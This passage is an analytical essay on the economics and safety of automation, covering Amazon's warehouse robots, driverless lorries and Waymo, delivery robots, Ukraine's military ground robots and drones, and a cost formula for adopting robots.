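Parcels per Amazon employee rose from about 175 in 2015 to 3,870, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in heise's *Amazon "employs" over one million robots*. Robots can explain only part of this rise. Multiplying 3,870 by 1.5 million employees gives about 5.8 billion parcels, close to the 5.9 billion orders Amazon's own delivery arm handled in 2023. Most of the rise therefore probably came from Amazon delivering parcels it used to give to the postal service and carriers such as UPS.

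Amazon's plans suggest that robots will mainly reduce future hiring. Internal documents reported by The New York Times in October 2025 projected that automation could let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033, while selling about twice as many products. Amazon called the documents incomplete. A company can avoid hiring people without dismissing anyone, though there would still be fewer jobs than otherwise. Headlines such as *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) make this sound like mass layoffs.

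Independent evidence on how robots affect employment is much better for factories than for warehouses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. That is a reason for concern about warehouses, but shelf-carrying robots in an industry that was growing fast may affect employment quite differently from welding arms in a shrinking one.

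### Injuries

The evidence on injuries is more direct but mixed. A study in the labour journal *ILR Review* found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). The minor injuries were linked to strain from repeated movements.

Both results make sense if robots take over the walking and lifting while the worker stands in one place and repeats the same reach all day. In Reddit posts that the researchers also studied, workers described robotic warehouses as physically easier but mentally more tiring. Fortune (2025) notes that Amazon has at times raised its targets for pickers and stowers after introducing robots. Some of the harm may therefore come from the pace managers set, which they could change without removing the robots.

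The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates in Amazon's robotic warehouses in data from 2017 to 2020. This doesn't necessarily contradict the academic study, which found a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in minor ones. With those changes, total injuries rise if a traditional warehouse has more than about half as many minor injuries as severe ones.

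Amazon calls the coalition's findings flawed and out of date. It says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). That figure covers warehouses with and without robots, so it can't show which kind is safer.

### Driverless freight

The economic case for automating lorries looks very strong between cities. American rules let a driver work at the wheel for at most 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, while a driverless lorry needs to stop only for fuel, inspections and repairs. Motorways also have no pedestrians or traffic lights, so most developers plan to automate the long middle of the journey and leave the streets at either end to human drivers.

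Aurora Innovation, an American company, began carrying commercial loads between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which made the lorries, asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, though the observer doesn't drive. The company later added routes to El Paso and Phoenix. The trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles and takes around 15 hours, longer than one human driver can legally drive without a long break. Aurora had driven about 250,000 miles without a human driver by January 2026.

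Kodiak, a competitor that also develops military vehicles, started with an easier task. Its driverless lorries carry sand for oil and gas drilling in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, mostly on private roads, which is similar to autonomous haulage in a mine. In Sweden, Einride has built electric lorries with no cab, which drive short fixed routes while a person supervises remotely.

These fleets are tiny compared with the thousands of driverless trucks in mines, and they have driven too few miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so almost any competent driver could be expected to drive 250,000 miles without a serious crash.

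### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the best measured case of driverless cars on public roads. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. Staff can advise a car remotely when its software has trouble with a situation, but the car still drives itself.

Waymo compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of comparable human drivers. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends partly on which drivers count as "comparable", but that choice alone probably wouldn't produce a gap this large. The data are too limited for a reliable comparison of deaths, because human drivers would cause only three or four over that distance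 at the national rate.

Despite Waymo's low crash rate, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure. One car had also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

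The two records are compatible. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury statistics, even though such entries can put road crews at risk. Closures are also rare compared with ordinary driving, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent overall safety record.

Road closures and slowdowns are much easier for self-driving trucks to handle in a mine, where staff can lock the area on the trucks' map. On a freeway, a contractor puts out cones, or a patrol car weaves across the lanes to slow everyone down. Human drivers understand what the officer wants even if they have never seen the maneuver before. Road authorities could send closures directly to self-driving vehicles, but thousands of contractors and police officers would have to report every change promptly.

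Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five US areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt this year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

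The police can deal individually with a human driver who misreads a road closure, but when the same software drives every car, a fault in one is a reason to stop them all. A single state's decision can then affect cities a thousand miles away. Waymo could keep working on city streets, but a freight company whose lorries drive themselves only on motorways would have had to stop altogether or put the drivers back.

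### Why delivery robots spread slowly

Starship Technologies makes delivery robots that avoid most of these dangers. Each is a box on wheels that carries meals along the pavement at about four miles an hour. At that speed it can stop almost immediately, and it is too small to do much damage if it fails to stop.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee saw the robots at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. Six years later, he told Ajeya Cotra that the company was far bigger but the robots were still not everywhere. The company says it had about 2,700 robots in late 2025, eleven years after it was founded.

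Lee doesn't know exactly why growth was so slow, but he doubts that the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that growth was slowed by the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins. University campuses also suit the robots unusually well, because they have wide paths and many customers close together. In a suburb the trips are longer, and in a block of flats the customer has to come downstairs.

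Low margins make even a little human help expensive. If a robot makes ten deliveries a day and earns $3 on each, a technician who costs $200 a day would have to keep seven robots running to cover the wage. The company would also have to pay for the robots and for someone to rescue any that get stuck.

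## Military robots

In less than eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots, mainly to carry ammunition, food and water to soldiers. Starship, by comparison, took eleven years to build up a fleet of about 2,700 delivery robots. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes how Ukraine's robots take over the last few kilometres of the supply line, where lorries can no longer go. Nearly all of them are driven remotely by a person, so Ukraine's army is well behind the mining industry in autonomy despite its many robots.

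### Counting Ukraine's missions

Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). By the end of November the year's total had reached 203,019, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026).

November's 31,769 missions were a record, but growth has slowed. The monthly figure rose by 26% in August, 13% in September, 10% in October and only 1% in November, based on UNN's *Более 200 тысяч миссий за 11 месяцев* (2026) and UNITED24's August figure. Because November is a day shorter than October, the daily rate rose by more, nearly 5%. Weather may partly explain the slowdown. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, the commander of a robot unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that robots once handled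 up to 80% of logistics in summer, but that their share then fell to about 50% because of worse weather and a shortage of machines.

Units log their own missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield management software. Specialists from Brave1, a government body that promotes defence technology, then check the results. Later corrections are small. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), published in August, gave the July figure as 19,969, and by December the figure was 19,935.

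The units gain from a high count, though, because they earn points for verified missions and can spend them on new robots, drones and jamming equipment in Brave1's online market, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). This gives a unit a reason to report trips it would once have left unrecorded and, depending on the scoring rules, perhaps to split one load between two trips. Brave1 isn't neutral either, since it both checks the missions and runs the market that supplies the robots. The ministry has also been inconsistent about which missions it counts. It first described March's missions as "combat and logistical", but later listed the same month's figure under logistics and evacuation alone.

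Some of the growth may also come from better reporting. DELTA's system for planning and reporting these missions was new in December 2025, when 82 units joined in two weeks, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). Bidochko reports that the number of units using ground robots then rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit went from about 64 to 61, so all the growth in missions over those months came from more units taking part. Many of the added units were presumably new to robots, but others may have already had robots and only started reporting their missions.

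The total also leaves out failed trips, so it doesn't show how many robots Ukraine loses. Near the city of Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived an average of two trips, according to The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026). That can't be typical of the whole front. At two trips each, the roughly 112,000 missions up to the end of August would have used about 56,000 robots, more than twice as many as the ministry had ordered this year. One soldier said his unit made 18 trips with a single robot in a month, spending 88.5 hours on the move, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

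### Supply came before combat

Lorries bring supplies to a point well behind the front. Soldiers move them onto pickups, then onto quad bikes or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. Russian drones watch the last part of the route so closely that almost any movement can be deadly. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of their intended strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold between 5 and 10 kilometres of front. Carrying water is a poor use of those fighters, and a robot can do it even if it can't fight well.

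In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion just for ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Bidochko takes these figures from an interview with a member of the brigade, and reports that Khartiia, another leading robot unit, also considers logistics its robots' most important job. The 3rd Assault Brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

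The brigade was an early adopter and may not be typical. In July 2025 one of its platoon commanders said it had 50% to 60% of all the ground robots in Ukraine's forces, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade accounts for 50-60% of all robotic systems* (2025). The Insider quotes a very different breakdown for the army's robots from Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer at army command. He says 47% of missions are logistics and evacuation, around 25% are engineering, which includes laying and clearing mines, and about 28% are combat and special missions.

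These figures are hard to reconcile fully because Rovensky's last category could include robots that blow themselves up in trenches, guard crossroads or carry jammers, and a brigade might label some of these differently. Assaults in the narrow sense are certainly rare. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts them in the dozens in total. Even by Rovensky's figures, robots are used more for hauling than for fighting.

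Most robot hauling trips carry supplies toward the front. In December 2025, Ukraine verified 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations.

Despite high mission counts, supplies don't always reach everyone. In April 2026 a scandal broke over soldiers of the 14th Mechanised Brigade near Kupyansk, who had repeatedly gone without food and water. According to the General Staff's account in LB.ua's *If there’s a chance to replenish supplies at positions* (2026), Russian strikes on river crossings had made deliveries harder, and the brigade's command had hidden the problem. Heavy aerial drones also deliver a lot of supplies, including almost all the food, water and ammunition that some of the most forward positions receive.

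### A rescue and a failed assault

In autumn 2025, a seriously wounded Ukrainian soldier was trapped in a settlement under Russian control. The 1st Separate Medical Battalion lost six robots in six attempts to get him out. In November, 33 days after his injury, a seventh robot reached him. The battalion had developed this model itself, with an armoured capsule for the patient. The robot drove 64 kilometres in all, the last 37 on a wheel damaged by a mine. A drone also attacked, but the capsule protected the soldier and he survived, The Insider reports.

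Six robots were lost for one rescue, but the alternative was to send people along the same route. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, around $340,000, in compensation for each soldier killed. The Insider estimates that this would buy and deploy about 35 robots, so the six lost machines cost roughly a sixth of one such payment, or somewhat more if armoured models are expensive. An army that compares costs in this way can use robots that fail most of the time, a failure rate no warehouse or road freight company could accept.

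Robots are also slow at evacuating the wounded. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away, an average of about 2 kilometres an hour. The wounded sometimes help on the way. In one winter evacuation, three injured soldiers on the same robot watched the sky for drones and wiped mud and ice off its camera.

Armed robots have done best when they could stay in one place or had a simple target. One with a machine gun guarded a village crossroads for about six weeks. Its operators sent it out each morning and brought it back each evening, and no Russian troops got through. In December 2024 Khartiia attacked positions near the village of Hlyboke with a mix of remote-controlled air and ground machines. *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025) analysed the operation for the US Army. In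 April 2026 President Zelensky reported that ground robots and drones had captured a position and taken prisoners without infantry.

In early November 2026, Ukrainian media reported a much bigger attack, in which the Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman with no soldiers alongside. Eighteen carried anti-tank weapons, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives to detonate in the trenches. The attack failed, and 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) cites Russian sources who said they had stopped it with aerial drones. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won, but expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building many more robots.

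Ukraine lost no soldiers in the attack, so it can try again. But ground robots are slow and easy to see from the air, and building more of them doesn't change that. They also struggle with obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Even if the 28 robots had reached the trenches, soldiers would probably still have had to search and hold the trenches themselves.

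### Who drives the robots

When Reuters visited NC13, the Third Army Corps' combat robot unit, its operators were in a command centre in the Kharkiv region, holding controllers and watching black-and-white video from the front. They fired a robot's machine gun into a line of trees while talking to one another over Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a similar attack north of Dobropillya, in which operators used three drones and two ground robots to kill five Russian soldiers.

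In Ukraine, a person generally steers each ground robot remotely for as long as it is moving, whereas a mine's control room needs only two people for about 25 trucks. One ground robot made 18 trips in 88.5 hours. If that pace were typical, November's missions would have taken about 156,000 hours of driving, or a month's full-time work for some 900 people.

Onboard AI helps with parts of the job:

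- Navigation software can hold a course, follow points on a map or turn back if the signal drops. Some aerial drones also compare what the camera sees with stored images of the ground, so that they can find their way when satellite signals are jammed.
- Target tracking software picks out people or vehicles in the video and keeps a camera or gun pointed at the one the operator selects. In July 2026 a sea drone carried a ground robot to Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. The robot had a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting.
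- Terminal guidance steers an attack drone over the last stretch of its flight. The pilot selects a target, and the software keeps the drone on course even if jamming or a hill then cuts the link.

During those last few seconds, nobody may be able to intervene. The drone still falls short of full autonomy, because a person chose the target and the software has little ability to notice and respond to surprises, such as a vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance or a soldier who is surrendering.

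Claims of greater autonomy may be overstated. 24 Kanal says that in a tactic called "Griffin", large drones set ground robots down more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then make their own way to their targets. But it describes the 28-robot attack, which it presents as a continuation of this tactic, as remotely controlled. It also lists AI among the things ground robots urgently need to withstand jamming.

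Jamming is a bigger problem on the ground than in the air because hills, buildings and trees block the signal. Many Ukrainian robots avoid this by using Starlink, a civilian satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. Russian units used it too until February 2026, when a change to the network cut off unregistered terminals in Ukraine. Most Russian units had to go back to radio, and within weeks their robots were losing the signal in any dip in the ground. Some Russian operators now have to stay close to the robot, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

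An army could convert the robots it already owns to self-driving, as the Roy Hill mine did with its trucks. But driving off-road under fire is much harder than following a mapped road at a mine, and a robot that survives only a few trips may not be worth fitting with an expensive computer.

### Russia's ground robots

Russia started later, and most of its early ground robots were modified Chinese models. Its best-known one today is the Kuryer, a tracked vehicle that can carry supplies, a machine gun or a jammer. Researchers have identified 32 Russian models and found evidence that at least 20 have been used in combat. Pro-war Russian media report thousands of Kuryers at the front, but this is hard to verify from outside the Russian army.

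Ukraine's figures for the Russian ground robots it has hit differ widely. Its drone units struck more than 3,000 between January and mid-September 2026, over 500 of them in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). By late November the figure for the year was over 4,000. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. Drone units earn points for strikes as well as for deliveries, and the larger figure may include robots that were only damaged or that two units both reported hitting.

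By 1 April 2026, analysts who count only losses shown in a published photo or video had recorded the loss of 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots. The Insider infers that Ukraine uses robots far more than Russia does. That's probably right, but losses also depend on how well each side's drones find and hit robots, and a wrecked robot is less likely to be photographed than a wrecked tank.

Price doesn't seem to be holding Russia back. The Insider's figures imply that a Kuryer chassis costs about $14,000, compared with roughly $10,000 to buy and deploy a Ukrainian robot. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, blames poor communications, bureaucracy and commanders' fear of losing equipment. The Insider concludes that a Russian commander may find it easier to risk a soldier than a robot. If so, armies can adopt the same machine at different speeds because they treat losses differently.

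### Aerial drones

Ground robots are a small part of the war in Ukraine compared with aerial drones. Ukrainian officials said their country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and President Putin said Russia's forces received more than 1.5 million that year. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but production has clearly been in the millions. Most of these drones are small and cheap, including first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into a target using the drone's camera feed.

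These drones have become the main cause of losses at the front. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Ukrainian officials have attributed 70% to 80% or more of Russian casualties to drones. The true share is uncertain because drones film their own hits and artillery doesn't. Drones may also be credited with losses that other weapons helped cause, as when a drone destroys a vehicle that a mine had already stopped or finds a target that artillery then hits.

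Nearly all FPV drones have a pilot. Terminal guidance, in which software steers the final approach, is spreading because many drones lose their signal just before they hit, when they drop low and the ground blocks it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If those figures hold up, one pilot could hit as many targets as several do now, without the software deciding whom to attack.

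Long-range attack drones are less autonomous than they look. Russia's Geran drones, based on an Iranian design, can fly hundreds of kilometres without a pilot, but the basic version only follows a route to coordinates entered before launch. This makes it more like a programmed factory arm than a driverless car. Interceptors need more AI because their targets are fast and there is little time to steer. UNITED24 reports that an AI-powered interceptor has shot down a jet-powered Geran-5, Ukraine's first success against that model.

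### Plans, orders and deliveries

Military robots often appear in the news when a minister announces a target, again when the government signs a contract, and again when the machines arrive. Long gaps can separate these stages, as with Ukraine's ground robots. In spring 2026 the defence ministry planned to contract 25,000 in the first half of the year, a target that then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov repeated in Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026). By 20 August it had contracted more than 22,000, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025 but apparently still short of its end-of-June target.

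Figures for deliveries are scarcer. By about June, units had received 1,028 ground robots through DOT-Chain Defence, a state weapons marketplace, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). The robots cost about 474,000 hryvnias (nearly $11,000) each on average. Others reach the front through central purchases, Brave1's market and donations, so the total delivered must be much higher, but it could still be well below 22,000.

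The word "delivered" can mislead. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) uses it in the headline for equipment that the article describes as ordered by units.

Targets for replacing soldiers are even less certain. The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. One of its commanders says that robots replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during an offensive in September and October. That figure is probably the number of soldiers it would have taken to carry the same loads and evacuate the same casualties on foot, since it can't be the number who left the army. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* says that Ukraine's aim is not to replace soldiers.

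The United States spends far more than Ukraine on military technology but has had trouble turning plans into large fleets. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By most accounts it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. In late 2025 the Army, which was buying about 50,000 drones a year, said it wanted to buy at least a million within two to three years. The Pentagon also began a programme to buy several hundred thousand cheap attack drones in four rounds, starting with about 30,000.

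The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, including $9.4 billion for aircraft and only $210 million for ground vehicles. In 2025 the Army dropped its main programme for a robotic combat vehicle. Its planners expected wars in which aircraft and ships would matter most, and they didn't have Ukraine's urgent need for ground robots to carry water to soldiers in trenches.

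China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for robots. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it showed armed ground robots, large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft built to fly alongside fighter jets. The organisers said the equipment was in service, but the parade did not show how many of each the army owns. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and laws that require companies to cooperate with state security bodies. China has most of the world's driverless mining trucks and over half of last year's new factory robots, so it could probably expand a military fleet faster than its known orders suggest.

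Russia has fielded more machines in combat than either, but keeps much of its defence budget secret. In November 2025 it set up a separate branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems. Its factories depend heavily on Chinese parts, and sanctions have done little to stop the supply.

| Country | Announced | Ordered or funded | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 25,000 ground robots under contract by mid-2026 | More than 22,000 by 20 August | 1,028 through one marketplace by about June |
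| United States | A million Army drones in two to three years | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 | About 50,000 Army drones a year in 2025 |
| China | A modernised, AI-equipped military by 2035 | No separate figure | Various models on parade, numbers unknown |
| Russia | A new branch for uncrewed systems | Largely secret | 1.5 million drones in 2024, by its own account |

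The rows aren't directly comparable, because a cheap FPV drone, a tracked supply robot and a jet-powered aircraft each count as one machine. Most of the machines in the Ukrainian and Russian rows also have human operators. Budgets for "military AI" are hard to compare too, because they can include software that sorts satellite images or schedules repairs. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide spending on military AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The American figure for 2026 is larger partly because it includes whole aircraft and boats.

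### The people behind the robots

A Ukrainian robot unit needs operators, mechanics, planners and instructors, and most of their work is hard to automate.

- **Repair:** Reuters found mechanics in a cramped workshop near the front preparing a row of four-wheeled robots for battle. Similar workshops have appeared all along the 1,200-kilometre line. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade has fitted some robots with towing gear to bring back broken ones, but people still have to fix them.
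- **Launch and recovery:** Soldiers load the robot, charge or change its battery and take it to its starting point. In November a photographer near Druzhkivka caught an air defence crew helping a robot that had driven onto sandy ground.
- **Resupply:** Someone at the other end must unload the cargo. An armed robot also needs people to refill its ammunition, which limits how long it can hold a position alone.
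- **Training:** Ukraine opened its first school for ground robot operators in November 2024, and by mid-2026 the ministry had certified seven private ones. Some operators still learn on real missions, as Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes.
- **Target approval:** A person normally decides what an armed robot may shoot at, whether or not the law requires it.

Using more military robots requires more people to operate and repair them, as the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* emphasises. Better software could reduce the number of drivers fairly quickly, perhaps to one for every several robots. It would reduce the need for mechanics much less, because front-line robots are often damaged or lost, whereas a mining truck runs for years on a maintained road.

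Automating target approval saves little labour, because an operator may need only a few seconds to confirm a target. It does make the weapon faster and lets it keep working when the link to its operator is down. Both advantages matter most in heavy fighting against an enemy with good jammers, which is when commanders will be under the most pressure to let the software decide.

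## Why some sectors automate before others

Driverless trucks are common in Chinese coal mines but almost unknown on building sites. Ukrainian soldiers rely on robots that a mining company would reject as too fragile. Much of this difference comes from how much each buyer saves and pays, which a short formula can estimate.

### A simple adoption test

A buyer gains from a robot if:

*h*(*w* + *pV*) > *K*/*T* + *m* + *q*

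The left side is what the robot saves in a year, and the right side is what it costs.

- *h* is the number of workers the robot replaces, averaged over the whole year, including the time it sits idle.
- *w* is the yearly cost of one worker. At a remote mine this includes flights and lodging as well as pay.
- *p* is the worker's yearly chance of death or grave injury on the job.
- *V* is what the buyer would pay to avoid one such death or injury.
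- *K* is the purchase price, including installation. If the buyer needs a truck anyway, *K* is only the extra cost of a driverless one.
- *T* is the robot's working life in years.
- *m* is the yearly cost of upkeep and supervision.
- *q* is the expected yearly cost of failures, such as stoppages and damaged goods.

*V* is the hardest term to set. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per death avoided when it weighs safety measures against their cost. That is the total 10,000 people would pay to prevent one expected death if each would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Companies and armies may use much lower values.

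All the numbers in this table are illustrative. Some come from published estimates, but none describes a real buyer.

| Term | Fleet of mine trucks | Building-site robot | Front-line supply robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 38 | 0.5 | 4 |
| *w* | $150,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| *p* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 |
| *V* | $14.2 million | $14.2 million | $340,000 |
| **Yearly saving** | **$5.7 million** | **$36,000** | **$460,000** |
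| *K* | $5.7 million | $150,000 | $12,000 |
| *T* | 7 years | 5 years | About 3 weeks |
| *K*/*T* | $0.8 million | $30,000 | $192,000 |
| *m* | $1.1 million | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| *q* | $0.3 million | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| **Yearly cost** | **$2.2 million** | **$60,000** | **$252,000** |

### The mine truck: wages around the clock

Most of the mining inputs come from a 2014 student project by Brundrett, which relies on a doctoral thesis about a single mine, so they are old and rough. At that mine, each manned truck lost about five hours a day to breaks, shift changes and driving to and from the parking area. Nine trucks working 19 hours a day do about as much as seven working 24, so seven driverless trucks could replace nine manned ones.

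A fleet of seven driverless trucks at $5 million each costs slightly less than a fleet of nine ordinary trucks at $4 million each, so the extra cost of automating comes from the $6.7 million for the communications network, installation and training.

Staffing one truck day and night takes 4.2 drivers, allowing for shifts, time off and absences, so the nine trucks need 38. Wages make up about 99% of the saving. Even with *V* at $14.2 million, safety adds only about $54,000 a year. On these numbers, safety would rarely decide a purchase, although mining companies talk about it a great deal.

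With the other inputs unchanged, the fleet pays for itself if a driver costs more than about $57,000 a year. Brundrett gives typical salaries of $130,000 to $150,000 in the Pilbara (Western Australia's iron ore region), $60,000 to $70,000 in Chile and $30,000 or less in Peru. The fleet would therefore not pay for itself at a Peruvian mine. Brundrett also estimates a fuel saving of about $1 million a year. Including it would lower the threshold to about $30,000, so a Peruvian mine would come close to breaking even at best.

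The number of hours a mine operates matters as much as the wage it pays. If the same mine worked a single shift, it would need only about nine drivers, and the saving would fall to $1.4 million, against costs of about $1.8 million. Lighter use would make the trucks last longer, so automation might roughly break even, but it would no longer be clearly profitable. Caterpillar's *Cat® Autonomy Solutions* describes a quarry in Virginia where the company automated four trucks on a single shift in 2024. It was the first quarry Caterpillar automated, so the company and the quarry's operator may have valued the experience more than the immediate saving.

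*Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining* (Bellamy and Pravica, 2011) describes rising labour costs as a reason for mines to automate. World Coal's *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation* estimates that a 20% productivity gain would cut an Australian coal mine's costs by 12%, or about $3.40 a tonne. More than 60% of that saving would come from labour. If the mine neither reduced its workforce nor raised output, it would save only about $1 a tonne.

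Removing the driver can also change which size of truck a mine should buy. *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks* (Malykhanov and Vosloo, 2024) compared 40-ton and 100-ton trucks in a simulated North American mine. Compared with manned 100-ton trucks, manned 40-ton trucks reduced the mine's value by 9%, because they needed more people and congested the roads. Driverless 40-ton trucks raised it by 31%, and driverless 100-ton trucks raised it by 23%. A company that sells driverless systems requested the study, so the size of the gain should be treated with some caution. But the logic is sound, and it may help explain why China's driverless fleets use so many small trucks.

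### The building-site robot: idle time

The building-site robot does the work of two people, but only for a quarter of the year. The rest of the time it is in storage, on a lorry or waiting for another trade to finish. Its average *h* is therefore 0.5, while the contractor still pays the full purchase price.

At these prices the robot would have to work about 42% of the year to break even. Making it faster may not help. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the bricklaying robot Hadrian X can build a traditional four-bedroom home in one day. The robot then sits idle unless another site is ready the next morning.

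A hire company could keep the robot busier by moving it between contractors. That would raise *h*, but also *m*, because someone has to transport the robot and set it up each time. The hire company would do best where many similar sites are close together, such as on a large housing estate.

### The front-line robot: the value of a soldier

Ground robots in Ukraine are cheap but don't last long. The Termit, a tracked Ukrainian supply robot, starts at $12,000 and carries up to 300 kilograms, according to its maker's figures in the Odessa Journal. Small Wars Journal puts the price of ground robots at $10,000 to $30,000. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, quotes a Khartiia commander as saying that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions but now last three or four because of FPV drones and mines.

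The robot in this example makes 18 trips a month, as one Ukrainian unit's did. At the older survival rate, the army would lose about 16 robots a year to keep one running. That one robot would spare four soldiers from carrying supplies. If each soldier faced a 1 in 4 yearly risk of death or grave injury, this would prevent one such casualty a year on average.

The wages saved would cover less than half the robot's cost. The robot passes the test only because of *pV*, the expected cost of a soldier's death, and it passes even with *V* set at $340,000, roughly what Ukraine pays in compensation when a soldier dies.

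If each robot lasted three or four missions, the army would use up about 62 a year and the total cost would rise to around $800,000. The robot would then be worth its cost only if the army valued a casualty at about $680,000 or more, twice the compensation. That is still less than 5% of the American transport figure, and compensation doesn't include the cost of recruiting and training a replacement. An army that put a much lower value on its soldiers would send them instead, which may partly explain why Russian commanders have been slower to use robots.

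The Khartiia commander says the army needs "Arabian steeds" rather than "Persian elephants", presumably meaning robots that are quicker and harder to hit. In the formula, doubling the number of trips a robot survives has the same effect as halving its price. The army can also save on upkeep. Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, points out that manufacturers don't follow common standards, which makes large fleets difficult to run. Mechanics need different parts and training for different models.

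### Why armies accept remote operation

The formula also helps explain why the army with the most robots in combat automates so little of their driving. Remote operation removes the danger to the driver, who still has to be paid. It would save the mine the $54,000 a year from safety but almost none of the $5.7 million in wages. Most of the benefit to the army comes from avoiding casualties, so a remotely driven robot is already worth buying.

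Mining dozers fall between these cases. Campbell reports 19 dozer rollovers in Queensland's coal mines between February 2022 and August 2023, so there is a safety reason to take the operator out of the cab. But Campbell notes that remote control adds equipment and support costs without immediately raising productivity. Productivity rises when one person can supervise several dozers.

This suggests that civilian companies will mostly wait until robots are autonomous to buy them in large numbers, while armies at war will buy them before they are autonomous and add autonomy later. Jamming and the shortage of operators give those armies strong reasons to add it.

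### What the formula leaves out

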